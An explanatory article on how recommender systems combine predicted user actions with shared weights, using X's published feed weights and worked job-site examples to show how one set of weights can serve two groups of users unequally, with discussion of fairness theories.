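# Preference misspecification in recommender systems and unequal utility between groups of users

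## How a recommender turns predictions into a ranking

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, films, products, job advertisements or other items to show a person, out of far more than anyone could look through. Most large ones predict several things the person might do with an item, such as clicking, replying or applying, rather than directly predicting whether the item is good for them. They then add up these predictions with weights, so a reply may count ten times as much as an equally likely click. Preference misspecification is a mismatch between what raises this sum and what users value. It gives people poor recommendations even when every prediction is accurate, and because people want different things, it can serve one group of users worse than another.

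The term comes from *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), which proves a bound on how much better off one group can be than another when a platform uses the wrong weights for both. The theorem treats the choice of predicted behaviours and the formula as given, but the term also fits mistakes in those.

### One request, from millions of items to one

A job site may hold millions of adverts, too many to examine closely while a page loads. The first stage, retrieval, cuts them to a few hundred or a few thousand with a quick search for adverts that match the site's data about the user. Engineers often tune this stage on a single behaviour, such as clicks, by measuring how many of the adverts users later click were among those retrieved. Later stages cannot rank an advert that retrieval drops, however well it would have suited the user.

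Next, machine-learning models score each remaining advert by predicting the probability of each *outcome*, which is anything observable that the user may do with the advert. The outcome $Y_k$ equals 1 if the user does it (say, applies) and 0 if not, and $f_k$ is the predicted probability that $Y_k = 1$.

The last stage is the *serving model*. It multiplies each prediction by a number, the *serving weight* $\alpha_k$, adds up the results and shows the item with the highest total:

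$$\hat{j} = \arg\max_{j \in C} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, f_k(x, z_j)$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidate items that retrieval returned, $x$ is the platform's data about the user, $z_j$ is its data about item $j$, and $K$ is the number of outcomes. A feed sorts all the candidates by the same total.

Suppose a job site's models predict that one advert, job A, has a 40% chance of a click and a 5% chance of an application, while job B has 20% and 12%. If clicks and applications both have a weight of 1, job A scores 0.45 and job B 0.32, so the site shows job A. If applications have a weight of 5 instead, job A scores 0.65 and job B 0.80, so the site shows job B. With the same predictions, job B ranks first once the weight on applications exceeds about 2.9.

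Hsu and colleagues list Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify among the companies that state or suggest that they use some variant of this design. The design is appealing because a weighted sum is easy to understand and adjust.

### Who sets the weights

A product manager, or someone in a similar role, chooses the outcomes. They pick behaviours that seem to indicate whatever the team has to improve, such as growth of the network or *engagement*, meaning behaviour on the platform that the company treats as a sign of interest. According to Hsu and colleagues, they usually pick ten or fewer.

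A company can check a click prediction against its records, but it cannot use those records to determine the right weights, such as whether an application should count for five clicks or two, because different weights would have put different adverts on the page. Teams therefore run A/B tests, in which they serve one random set of users with the old weights and another with new ones, then compare the two groups on a measure the company cares about. Some teams adjust the weights by trial and error, and others use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes the next weights to try. Both methods select the weights that do best on the company's measure, averaged over everyone in the test.

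Predictions differ from user to user, but platforms usually combine them using the same weights for everyone. Setting separate weights for men and women, or for older and younger users, would treat people differently because of their demographic group, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Hsu and colleagues say this concern is why platforms commonly use a single global set of weights.

### The code behind X's feed

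X, formerly Twitter, has made an unusual amount of its recommender public. Its engineers released the code for the default "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* from Musk's AI company xAI, describes the same three stages. A component named Thunder collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts from everyone else. It turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

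For each candidate post, Phoenix then predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. The user might like, reply to, repost, quote, click on, share or linger over the post, watch its video, expand its photo, visit the author's profile, or follow the author. The user might also mark the post "not interested", or block, mute or report the author or post. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions such as blocking. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

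xAI wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That is a statement about the predictions. The model learns from users' histories what they are likely to do, while the weights, which fix what each action is worth, sit outside it.

The January documentation gave the formula without the numbers. The update of 15 May to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) kept the same fifteen actions and the same sum. The numbers came on 13 August, in a release that also split sharing into several separate actions. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed the main ones:

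| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Measured in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 40 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Share in the ordinary way | 2 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Click on an outside link | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
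| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

X multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. X's developers added a note explaining this on 14 August, after some readers concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. Suppose a post has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.2% chance of a copied link and a 0.005% chance of a report. The like adds 0.025, the reply 0.05 and the copied link 0.04, while the report subtracts about 0.012. The total is 0.103, which X multiplies by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author. The report subtracts less than half of what the like adds, and the reply adds twice as much as the like although it is five times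 less probable.

X keeps changing these numbers. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that, according to X's former head of product, the company boosted its reply prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts in July. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* compares successive releases and finds that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight on a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86.4 likes to 78.7 over the same period.

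Antipov notes that some parameters in the code depend on which experimental group a user is in, so the settings are only roughly the same for everyone at any moment. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers run the published settings, an objection several readers raised under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

### Utility and the true weights

To call a set of weights wrong, one needs something to compare it with. Hsu and colleagues start from *utility*, which is how good the recommendation is for the user by the user's own lights. They suppose that each group $g$ has *true preference weights* $\alpha^*(g)$, one for each outcome, that reflect what its members value. A group can be any set of users whose average one wants to compare with another's; theirs are demographic. The utility of showing item $\hat{j}$ to a user with features $x$ in group $g$ is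 then

$$U_g(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^*(g)\, Y_k^{\hat{j}} \;\middle|\; x \right]$$

This is the serving model's sum, but with the true weights in place of the serving weights and the user's actual behavior in place of the models' predictions. In the job site example, if an application is really worth five clicks to this user and the predictions are right, job A has a utility of 0.65 and job B has a utility of 0.80. With both serving weights at 1, the site shows job A. The difference of 0.15 is the user's *shortfall*, the utility lost because the site did not use this user's true weights.

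The definition assumes that two users with the same recorded features are equally likely to click or apply, whatever their group, and differ only in how much a click or an application is worth to them. This is a strong simplification, because real groups can differ in both likelihood and value.

Hsu and colleagues also assume that the predictions are *calibrated*. This means that users click on 30% of the adverts predicted to have a 30% chance of a click, and likewise for every other outcome and every combination of predictions. The best serving weights are then the true weights, or any positive multiple of them. A calibrated prediction equals the average outcome among items with the same predictions, so the sum of the predictions, weighted by the true weights, equals expected utility, and the item with the highest score has the highest expected utility. For weights in any other proportion,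 Hsu and colleagues construct a pair of items, like jobs A and B, for which the serving model picks the worse one.

Predictions can be calibrated without distinguishing good jobs from bad ones. For example, if users apply to 6% of all adverts, a model that predicts 6% for every advert is perfectly calibrated. The true weights make the best use of the platform's predictions, but those predictions may be poor.

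### Wrong weights, wrong outcomes, wrong formula

An ordinary prediction error is a mistake in $f_k$. Suppose the model gives job B a 5% chance of an application when the real figure is 12%. The company can find this error in its own records, because users will apply to such adverts more often than predicted, and can fix it with more data or a better model. Accuracy checks don't reveal preference misspecification, because users click and apply as often as the models predicted.

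The simplest case is a wrong weight on a sound outcome, as when the job site counts an application as one click instead of five. A wrong weight does harm only when it changes which item ranks first; for jobs A and B, a weight of 3 would have served this user as well as the correct 5. It is hard to tell whether real platforms make this mistake, because nobody records the true weights, but X may be an example. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) used data on millions of Twitter users to estimate how strongly each behaviour indicates that a person values a post. It assumed that people do not value posts on which they click "See less often", and inferred the rest from there. It found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. X's weights of August 2026 count a reply five times as much as a repost. The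 comparison is loose, because the estimates and the weights are five years apart and X may want conversation for other reasons, but if the older ordering still holds, X gives replies too much weight.

Other failures come from the outcomes being predicted. Milli and colleagues point out that people reply to posts because they are angry, click on things to find out what they are, and watch videos out of temptation. Lowering the weight on replies would make angry and friendly replies alike count for less. Platforms also change which outcomes they predict. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not predict whether a user would pause over a post, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed that omission, but X's 2026 list includes it. X has since written a rule that stops counting predicted replies for posts designed to attract them,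 though Mick could not confirm that the rule is switched on.

Sometimes the score leaves out the outcome that matters. A job site exists to get people hired, but a hire comes long after the click. If the site scores adverts only on clicks and applications, two adverts with equal numbers of each get the same score whatever the weights, even if one leads to twice as many hires.

Finally, the formula may be unable to express what people want. Suppose a user enjoys a post that draws both a like and a reply from them (worth +1), and regrets one that draws only a reply (worth −1). Two posts each have a 50% chance of a like and a 50% chance of a reply. The like and reply always occur together on the first post, so its utility is +0.5, and never on the second, so its utility is −0.5. Any weighted sum of the two probabilities scores the posts equally, even if the probabilities are predicted perfectly,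 because it ignores whether the like and reply occur together. Milli and colleagues built their model partly to infer utility from such combinations of behaviour. Researchers have also proposed multiplying outcomes, which suits a user who needs an item to be good in every respect, or taking the largest, which suits a user who needs it to be good in only one.

Scoring each item separately also misses preferences about the feed as a whole. X's model scores each post without regard to the other candidates, so the sum doesn't account for a fifth post by the same author being worth less to the reader than the first. X adjusts for this after scoring, using a multiplier that falls with each additional post by the same author, to a minimum of 0.25, and a separate program that moves similar posts apart.

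## How one shared set of weights can serve two groups unequally

If everyone who used a job site valued clicks and applications in the same proportion, one set of serving weights could be right for all of them. Hsu and colleagues prove this in a lemma for a single group, and the proof also shows what goes wrong when two groups that value different things share the weights.

### Why a group's own weights serve it best

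The lemma is that a group gets the most utility from its true weights, or any positive multiple of them, if predictions are calibrated, every weight is positive, and every advert has some chance of getting through retrieval.

Write $F_j$ for the full list of predictions about advert $j$. The proof starts from what group $g$ can expect to get out of the advert, given that list:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k^*(g)\,Y_k^j \;\Big|\; F_j\Big] = \sum_k \alpha_k^*(g)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_k^j \mid F_j\big] = \sum_k \alpha_k^*(g)\,f_k(x,z_j)$$

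The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which gives the middle expression. Because the predictions are calibrated, each average can then be replaced with the prediction. If the serving model's weights are the true ones, the result is the model's score, so the highest-scoring advert is the best one for the group. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change their order.

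Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove a similar result for a single yes-or-no outcome. Anyone can act on a calibrated prediction as if it were the true probability, whatever they stand to gain or lose. In their example of a rain forecast, someone who assigns a loss of 0.9 to getting wet and 0.1 to carrying an umbrella needlessly should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who minds the two equally should take it only when the chance is at least 50%. If the forecast is 30%, the first person should take an umbrella and the second should not. Shared serving weights apply one rule to both people, as if everyone had to carry umbrellas on the same days.

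The lemma shows that true weights are best only among rules that choose using the predictions. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) states the same restriction for decisions in general. The lemma's calibration condition is also harder to meet than it looks. In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) imagine two adverts that each have a 50% chance of a click, and a model that predicts either 40% or 60% for each, independently and at random. Its errors average zero for both adverts. But the site shows the advert with the higher prediction, which is 60% three times out of four, so the adverts it shows have an average prediction of 55% and a click rate of 50%. The model fails the lemma's condition because users click on only half of the adverts predicted at 60%. On real advertising data, Fan, Si and Zhang found calibration errors consistently above 3% unless they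 corrected for this problem.

### Two groups and two jobs

To rule out prediction error as a cause, suppose that all predictions are exact for a new pair of job adverts. For every user, job A has a 60% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application, while job B has a 30% chance of each.

The larger group, 80% of users, has true weights of 0.8 on a click and 0.2 on an application. These might be people with jobs who like to see what is out there. The smaller group has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and might be people who need work soon. For the larger group,

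$$U(A) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50, \qquad U(B) = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.30$$

and for the smaller group,

$$U(A) = 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20, \qquad U(B) = 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.30$$

The larger group is better off with job A and the smaller with job B. One set of weights gives one ranking, so the site has to put the same job at the top for everyone.

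| What the site shows | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A to everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Job B to everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Each group its best job | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The highest average utility that shared weights can achieve is 0.44, which comes from showing everyone job A. If the click weight is $w$ and the application weight is $1-w$, job A scores $0.1 + 0.5w$ and job B scores 0.3, so the system shows job A whenever $w$ is above 0.4. That range includes the larger group's own weights and equal weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Setting the weights halfway between the two groups' weights doesn't help the smaller group here. Its utility stays at 0.20 until $w$ drops below 0.4, when the system shows everyone job B and both groups get 0.30.

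The weights act as an exchange rate between clicks and applications. An application is worth a quarter of a click to the larger group and four clicks to the smaller group. Choosing job A over job B gains 0.3 clicks and loses 0.2 applications, or two thirds of an application for each extra click. That trade is worthwhile for the larger group but not for the smaller. The groups will disagree about any pair of adverts where each extra click means losing between a quarter of an application and four applications. Under the lemma, the site should use each group's own rate, but a single shared rate can't match both. A rate in between is wrong for both groups on some pairs. For example, equal weights would favour 0.3 more applications over 0.2 more clicks, although the larger group would be better off with the clicks.

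The lemma does still apply to the average. If $\pi_g$ is group $g$'s share of users, the average utility of an item is

$$\sum_g \pi_g \sum_k \alpha_k^*(g)\,f_k \;=\; \sum_k \Big(\sum_g \pi_g\,\alpha_k^*(g)\Big) f_k$$

The average utility across users is the utility of one imaginary user whose weights are the population's average, here 0.68 on a click and 0.32 on an application. A company that tunes its weights for the best average utility is in effect serving that user, who may not resemble anyone in the smaller group.

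The smaller group loses only partly because of its size. Job A gives each member of the larger group 0.20 more than job B does and each member of the smaller group 0.10 less, so it would still have the better average, 0.35 against 0.30, if the groups were equal in size. Job B would have the better average only if the group that prefers it made up more than two thirds of users.

Maximizing average utility can leave one group very badly off. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves this for a related problem, in which a developer with a limited budget decides whose preferences to collect. The maximum utility is 1. For any number between 0 and 1, however small, there is a case with two groups in which the choice that maximizes average utility leaves one group with that utility, although the budget would have allowed that group to reach 1.

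The site's staff would not find the problem in their records. Members of both groups click on job A 60% of the time and apply 10% of the time, so click rates and prediction errors would be the same for both groups, even though one group gets two and a half times the utility of the other.

How often the groups conflict depends on the adverts. When one advert beats another on both clicks and applications, both groups prefer it and any positive weights will rank it higher. Hsu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two shopping datasets, one of clothes and one of electronics, that they adapted for their experiments. The two outcomes in each dataset tended to occur together, possibly because of how the researchers had generated examples of items that users did not buy. They thought this was unrealistic, since a company would be unlikely to build two models to capture the same signal, so they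 reversed one outcome in each dataset. Their assumption about how companies choose outcomes is a reasonable guess, but the experiments can't show how often real users face choices like the one between jobs A and B.

### The gap and the shortfall

When everyone sees job A, the utility gap is 0.30. Of this, 0.10 is shortfall, the utility that the smaller group loses because the site does not use that group's true weights. The other 0.20 would remain even if each group saw its best job, because the site has no advert that suits the smaller group as well as job A suits the larger.

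The general relation is

$$\text{gap} = (\text{best}_L - \text{best}_S) + (\text{shortfall}_S - \text{shortfall}_L)$$

where $L$ and $S$ are the larger and smaller groups and "best" is a group's utility when the site serves it by its own true weights. With job A for everyone, this is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. With job B for everyone, it is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. The gap closes because the larger group now has a shortfall of 0.20, twice what the smaller group had before.

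The same gap can occur with very different shortfalls. Suppose the alternative to job A is job C, which has a 10% chance of a click and a 60% chance of an application. Job C would give the larger group 0.20 and the smaller group 0.50, an average of 0.26, so a site that maximizes the average would still show everyone job A.

| Jobs available | Gap when everyone sees A | Smaller group's best | Smaller group's shortfall |
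|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An auditor who measured only the gap would report 0.30 whether or not job C was available. If job A were the only advert, new weights could not help the smaller group. With job C available, the group's members get less than half the utility they could have had.

The gap also depends on putting both groups' utilities on one scale, which is disputed. Doubling the smaller group's true weights would not change which jobs it prefers, but it would raise its utility from job A to 0.40 and shrink the gap to 0.10. The group would still be better off with job B. The scale therefore affects the size of a group's shortfall but not whether it has one.

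Dividing a group's utility by its best possible utility removes differences in scale. *Equity by Design?* (2026) measures losses this way, comparing the total relevance of each user's list with that of the user's best possible list and averaging over the group. By this measure, the smaller group loses a third of its utility when everyone sees job A, and the larger group loses 40% when everyone sees job B. But the relevance scores have to reflect what users value. If everyone saw job A and the site used its own scores, calculated with the shared weights, it would find no loss for anyone, because those scores rank job A first for every user.

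Another test avoids comparing utilities between people. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, call a recommender envy-free if no user would prefer someone else's recommendations to their own. This test can detect when a site keeps its best adverts for some users, but it misses the shortfall here because everyone sees job A. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, make this point about all decisions that give everyone the same outcome.

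Ebadian and colleagues also describe a test that does work for shared outcomes, called the core. A group has a valid objection if some other outcome would give its members more utility than they get now, even after that utility is multiplied by the group's share of the population. When everyone sees job A, the smaller group has no valid objection, because its members would get 0.30 from job B, and 0.2 × 0.30 is 0.06, less than the 0.20 they already get. When everyone sees job B, the larger group has a valid objection, because its members would get 0.50 from job A, and 0.8 × 0.50 is 0.40, more than the 0.30 they already get. The core gives a small group little protection because it multiplies the utility the group could get elsewhere by the group's small share of the population.

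### Whether a gap without a shortfall is unfair

Suppose that the site can show each group its best job. The larger group gets 0.50, the smaller gets 0.30, and neither has a shortfall. Is the remaining gap of 0.20 unfair?

Do and colleagues think it fair to treat people differently as long as this suits each person's preferences better. They object to requiring equal utility because, when some people's best option is better than other people's, the only way to equalise is to make the best-served worse off "for the benefit of no one". For example, if job B replaced job A for the larger group, its members would lose 0.20 each and the smaller group would gain nothing.

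Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reducing inequality by making the better-off group worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many methods for making machine learning fairer level down because their designers measure fairness only as the difference between groups. They would rather set a minimum standard that the system must meet for every group. In *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, Ekstrand and Pera (2022) argue that users in most domains do not compete for good recommendations, so improving them for one group need not make them worse for another. They see a gap as a symptom of serving some users poorly, and warn that training a system to minimise the gap can make recommendations much worse for the majority. This argument applies less well to jobs than to films, since two people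 can see the same job advert but only one can fill the post.

Most theories of how to distribute utility between groups also give no reason to prefer 0.30 for both groups over 0.50 for the larger group and 0.30 for the smaller. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) lists four theories. Egalitarians want groups to be as equal as possible, and only they have a reason to lower the larger group's utility to 0.30. Under maximin, only the worst-off group's utility matters, and it is 0.30 either way. Prioritarians add up everyone's utility but give more weight to gains for the worse-off, so they prefer 0.50 and 0.30. Sufficientarians want every group above some minimum, and the smaller group is equally far above or below it in both cases.

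These theories disagree when the site must show everyone the same job. Maximin favours job B, which raises the worst-off group's utility from 0.20 to 0.30. But each member of the larger group would lose twice as much as each member of the smaller group would gain, and the larger group has four times as many people. A prioritarian would therefore choose job B only if a gain to someone in the smaller group counted for more than eight times as much as an equal loss to someone in the larger group. A sufficientarian would choose job B if the minimum acceptable utility were, say, 0.25.

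Temkin gives the best-known philosophical defence of the opposite view in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He holds that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view the gap of 0.20 is unfair even if nobody could do anything about it. Temkin accepts that levelling down may benefit no one, but denies that this makes equality worthless. The levelling down objection depends on the idea that a situation cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone, which he thinks is false. Many people believe, for instance, that there is something bad about the wicked flourishing, even when it harms nobody.

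Temkin need not recommend showing everyone job B, because he treats equality as one ideal among several, and the larger group's loss could easily outweigh the gain in equality. His opponents object even to this moderate egalitarianism. Parfit (2012) replied to those who hold it that a theory can reach acceptable verdicts overall and still be wrong about what makes an outcome better or worse.

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) distinguishes egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself from those who object to it only when it involves injustice, which requires that somebody did something wrong. Parfit points out that inequality nobody can avoid is the clearest case for telling these views apart, since people who care only about injustice don't object to it. They would have no complaint against the site if it really has no better job for the smaller group.

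A group has no shortfall when the site picks the best advert for it from those available, but the company also influences which adverts are available. It could sign up more employers that the smaller group wants to work for, or fix a retrieval stage that drops their adverts. Ekstrand and Pera give the example of a music service that works badly for listeners in one region because its data about their songs is poor. Better data would help those listeners much more than better weights would. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats comparisons between groups as a way to check for structural injustice, not as a definition of it. On this reading, a gap without a shortfall is a reason to investigate whether anyone has been unfair.

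How bad a gap in utility is also depends on who the groups are. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) examines which people have equal moral claims to the utility a system distributes. Equally qualified women and men have equal claims to good job recommendations, so a gap between them needs explaining. It is less obvious that someone browsing out of curiosity has the same claim as someone out of work, and a gap that favours the curious user looks worse than one that favours the unemployed user.

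People who see nothing wrong with inequality in itself may still care about the consequences of a gap. Parfit imagines two populations, one better off than the other, that don't know of each other, so the inequality between them can't cause envy or give one group power over the other. A gap between two groups of film viewers may be nearly as harmless. But on a job site, poorer recommendations for the smaller group can mean longer unemployment and lower pay, so the company has a reason to look for better jobs for that group before concluding that 0.30 is the best it can offer them.

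## Splitting the utility gap into its causes

In the example of jobs A and B, every user had the same chance of clicking and the same chance of applying, so the whole gap of 0.30 came from the groups valuing those outcomes differently. On a real job site, the groups would also differ in where they live, how much experience they have and what they have searched for, and the site may have better adverts for some users than for others. Hsu and colleagues therefore split the gap into three parts. One compares users with the same features, and the other two come from features more common in one group than in the other.

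### Same features, different features

Suppose a job site knows only whether its users live in a city or the country. Let group 1 be the larger group of users and group 0 the smaller. City residents get better recommendations because more employers advertise in cities. Members of group 0 get 0.10 less utility from the adverts they see than members of group 1 in the same location, because they value clicks and applications differently.

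| | Utility in the city | Utility in the country | Share living in the city | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.46 |
| Group 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.24 |

The gap is 0.22. To separate the effect of location from the effect of values, one needs a population of users whose features are common in both groups. The idea comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, who wanted to know why prediction models do worse in new places. One of their models predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% in Maryland. If $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ are the shares of the two populations that have features $x$, their shared distribution $S_X$ is

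$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_1(x)\,p_0(x)}{p_1(x)+p_0(x)}$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A feature that is rare in either group is rare in the shared population. On the job site, the formula gives 0.16 for the city and 0.16 for the country, so half of the shared population lives in each.

The gap then splits exactly:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[U_1]-\mathbb{E}_{S_X}[U_1]}_{\text{features found mainly in group 1}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S_X}[U_1-U_0]}_{\text{same features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S_X}[U_0]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[U_0]}_{\text{features found mainly in group 0}}$$

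Here $\mathbb{E}_{P_1}$, $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{S_X}$ are averages over group 1, group 0 and the shared population, and $U_1$ and $U_0$ are utilities computed with each group's true weights. The shared population's average utility would be 0.40 under group 1's weights and 0.30 under group 0's. Group 1 gains 0.06 (0.46 − 0.40) from having more city residents than the shared population, and group 0 loses 0.06 (0.30 − 0.24) from having more country residents. The remaining 0.10 (0.40 − 0.30) is the difference between users from the two groups who live in the same place.

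The site treats the groups identically, although that 0.10 looks like a sign of different treatment. Two users with the same features see the same advert, but it is worth less to one of them.

To estimate the shared population from real data, Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which population each record comes from. In a recommender, this model would predict a user's group from the user's features. If the training data has equal numbers from both groups, the analyst weights each member of group 1 by the estimated probability that someone with those features belongs to group 0, and vice versa. Users whose features clearly indicate their group therefore get little weight.

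The split depends on how the analyst defines the shared population. If 30% of the shared population were in the city instead of half, the two location parts would be 0.10 and 0.02 instead of 0.06 each. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between these two parts can be arbitrary, but found that their overall conclusions depended little on how they defined the shared population.

The choice of features matters more. If the analyst ignored location, all users would look alike and the whole gap of 0.22 would fall under "same features". If the analyst used every search and click the site had recorded, the second model might identify almost everyone's group. Hardly any users would then be comparable, and the "same features" part would describe an unusual minority. Cai and colleagues allow the analysis to use a chosen subset of the features, but someone still has to decide which differences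 between users count as an explanation.

The parts of the gap can also cancel out. If only 20% of group 1 and 70% of group 0 lived in the city, both groups would average 0.34, although members of group 0 would still get 0.10 less than members of group 1 living in the same place. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, describe a similar problem with categories of items. A job site might serve one group better on administrative jobs and the other better on managerial jobs, so that their total utilities are equal. They propose requiring equal utility within each category, which guarantees equal totals because a user's total utility is the sum of their utility in each category. They also note that a gap within a category may partly reflect how often each group wants that kind of job.

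### Theorem 3.1

Hsu and colleagues next put an upper limit on the part of the gap that comes from users with the same features. In their Theorem 3.1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_X}[U_1-U_0]\;\le\;\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{S_X}\Big[\,|\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k^*(0)|\,|Y_k-f_k| \;+\; |\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k|\,f_k \;+\; |\alpha_k-\alpha_k^*(0)|\,f_k\Big]$$

where $Y_k$ and $f_k$ are the outcomes and predictions for the advert that the site shows. The term with $|Y_k-f_k|$ is about prediction, since $Y_k-f_k$ is the *residual*, the difference between what the user did and what the model predicted. The other two terms measure how far the serving weights are from group 1's true weights and from group 0's.

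The proof takes four steps. Two users with the same features see the same advert and are equally likely to click or apply, so their utilities differ only through their true weights:

$$U_1(x)-U_0(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k^*(0)\big)\,Y_k\;\Big|\;x\Big]$$

Replacing $Y_k$ with $(Y_k-f_k)+f_k$ changes nothing but separates the residual from the prediction:

$$=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k^*(0)\big)(Y_k-f_k)+\sum_k \big(\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k^*(0)\big)f_k\;\Big|\;x\Big]$$

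Subtracting the serving weight $\alpha_k$ and adding it back brings the platform's choice into the second sum:

$$\sum_k \big(\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k^*(0)\big)f_k=\sum_k \big(\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k\big)f_k+\sum_k \big(\alpha_k-\alpha_k^*(0)\big)f_k$$

Finally, no number is larger than its absolute value, so replacing each factor with its absolute value cannot lower the total. Averaging over the shared population gives the theorem.

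Hsu and colleagues use the result to argue that checking each prediction model for fairness is not enough, because the terms for the weights remain even if the predictions are perfect. They are right, as the example of jobs A and B shows with exact predictions and a gap of 0.30, although their result cannot prove it because it gives only an upper limit, and a gap of at most 0.42 may be zero. Earlier researchers had shown that a system can be unfair even if each of its components is fair. Sinha and Beutel (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, proved conditions under which fair components do make a fair system.

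### Testing the bound on two jobs

The two-job example is an easy test of the theorem. All users have the same features, so the "same features" part accounts for the whole gap. The serving weights that maximize average utility are 0.68 on a click and 0.32 on an application. With these weights, everyone sees job A, which has a 60% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application.

| | Clicks | Applications | Total |
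|---|---|---|---|
| Residual term | 0.288 | 0.108 | 0.396 |
| Distance from the larger group's weights | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.084 |
| Distance from the smaller group's weights | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.336 |
| Bound | 0.648 | 0.168 | 0.816 |

The bound is about 0.82, and the true gap is 0.30. Utility in this example lies between 0 and 1, so the bound rules out very little.

Almost half of the bound comes from the residual term, even though the predictions are exact. A user either clicks or does not, so even a perfect prediction of 60% is off by 0.4 when the user clicks and by 0.6 when the user does not. The average absolute error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. For an outcome with probability $p$, it is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero only if the outcome is certain. The term measures how unpredictable users are as well as how good the model is, so improving the model cannot eliminate it.

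The signed errors average zero because clicks raise the residual as much as missing clicks lower it. The last line of Hsu and colleagues' proof keeps the sign, and the absolute value appears only in their statement of the theorem. If the sign is kept and the predictions are calibrated in the shared population, the residual term disappears and the bound falls to 0.42. This is still larger than the true gap because the bound adds the sizes of differences that partly cancel. The larger group gets 0.36 more than the smaller from the clicks on job A and 0.06 less from the applications, so the true gap is 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30, not 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42.

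Even this tighter bound cannot help a company choose weights. If $\alpha_k$ lies anywhere between the two groups' true weights, its distances from them add up to the distance between the two groups. Moving the serving weights towards the smaller group's reduces one term and raises the other by the same amount.

| Weight on a click | Job shown | Distance from larger group | Distance from smaller group | Sum | Full bound | True gap |
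|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.68 | A | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | A | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
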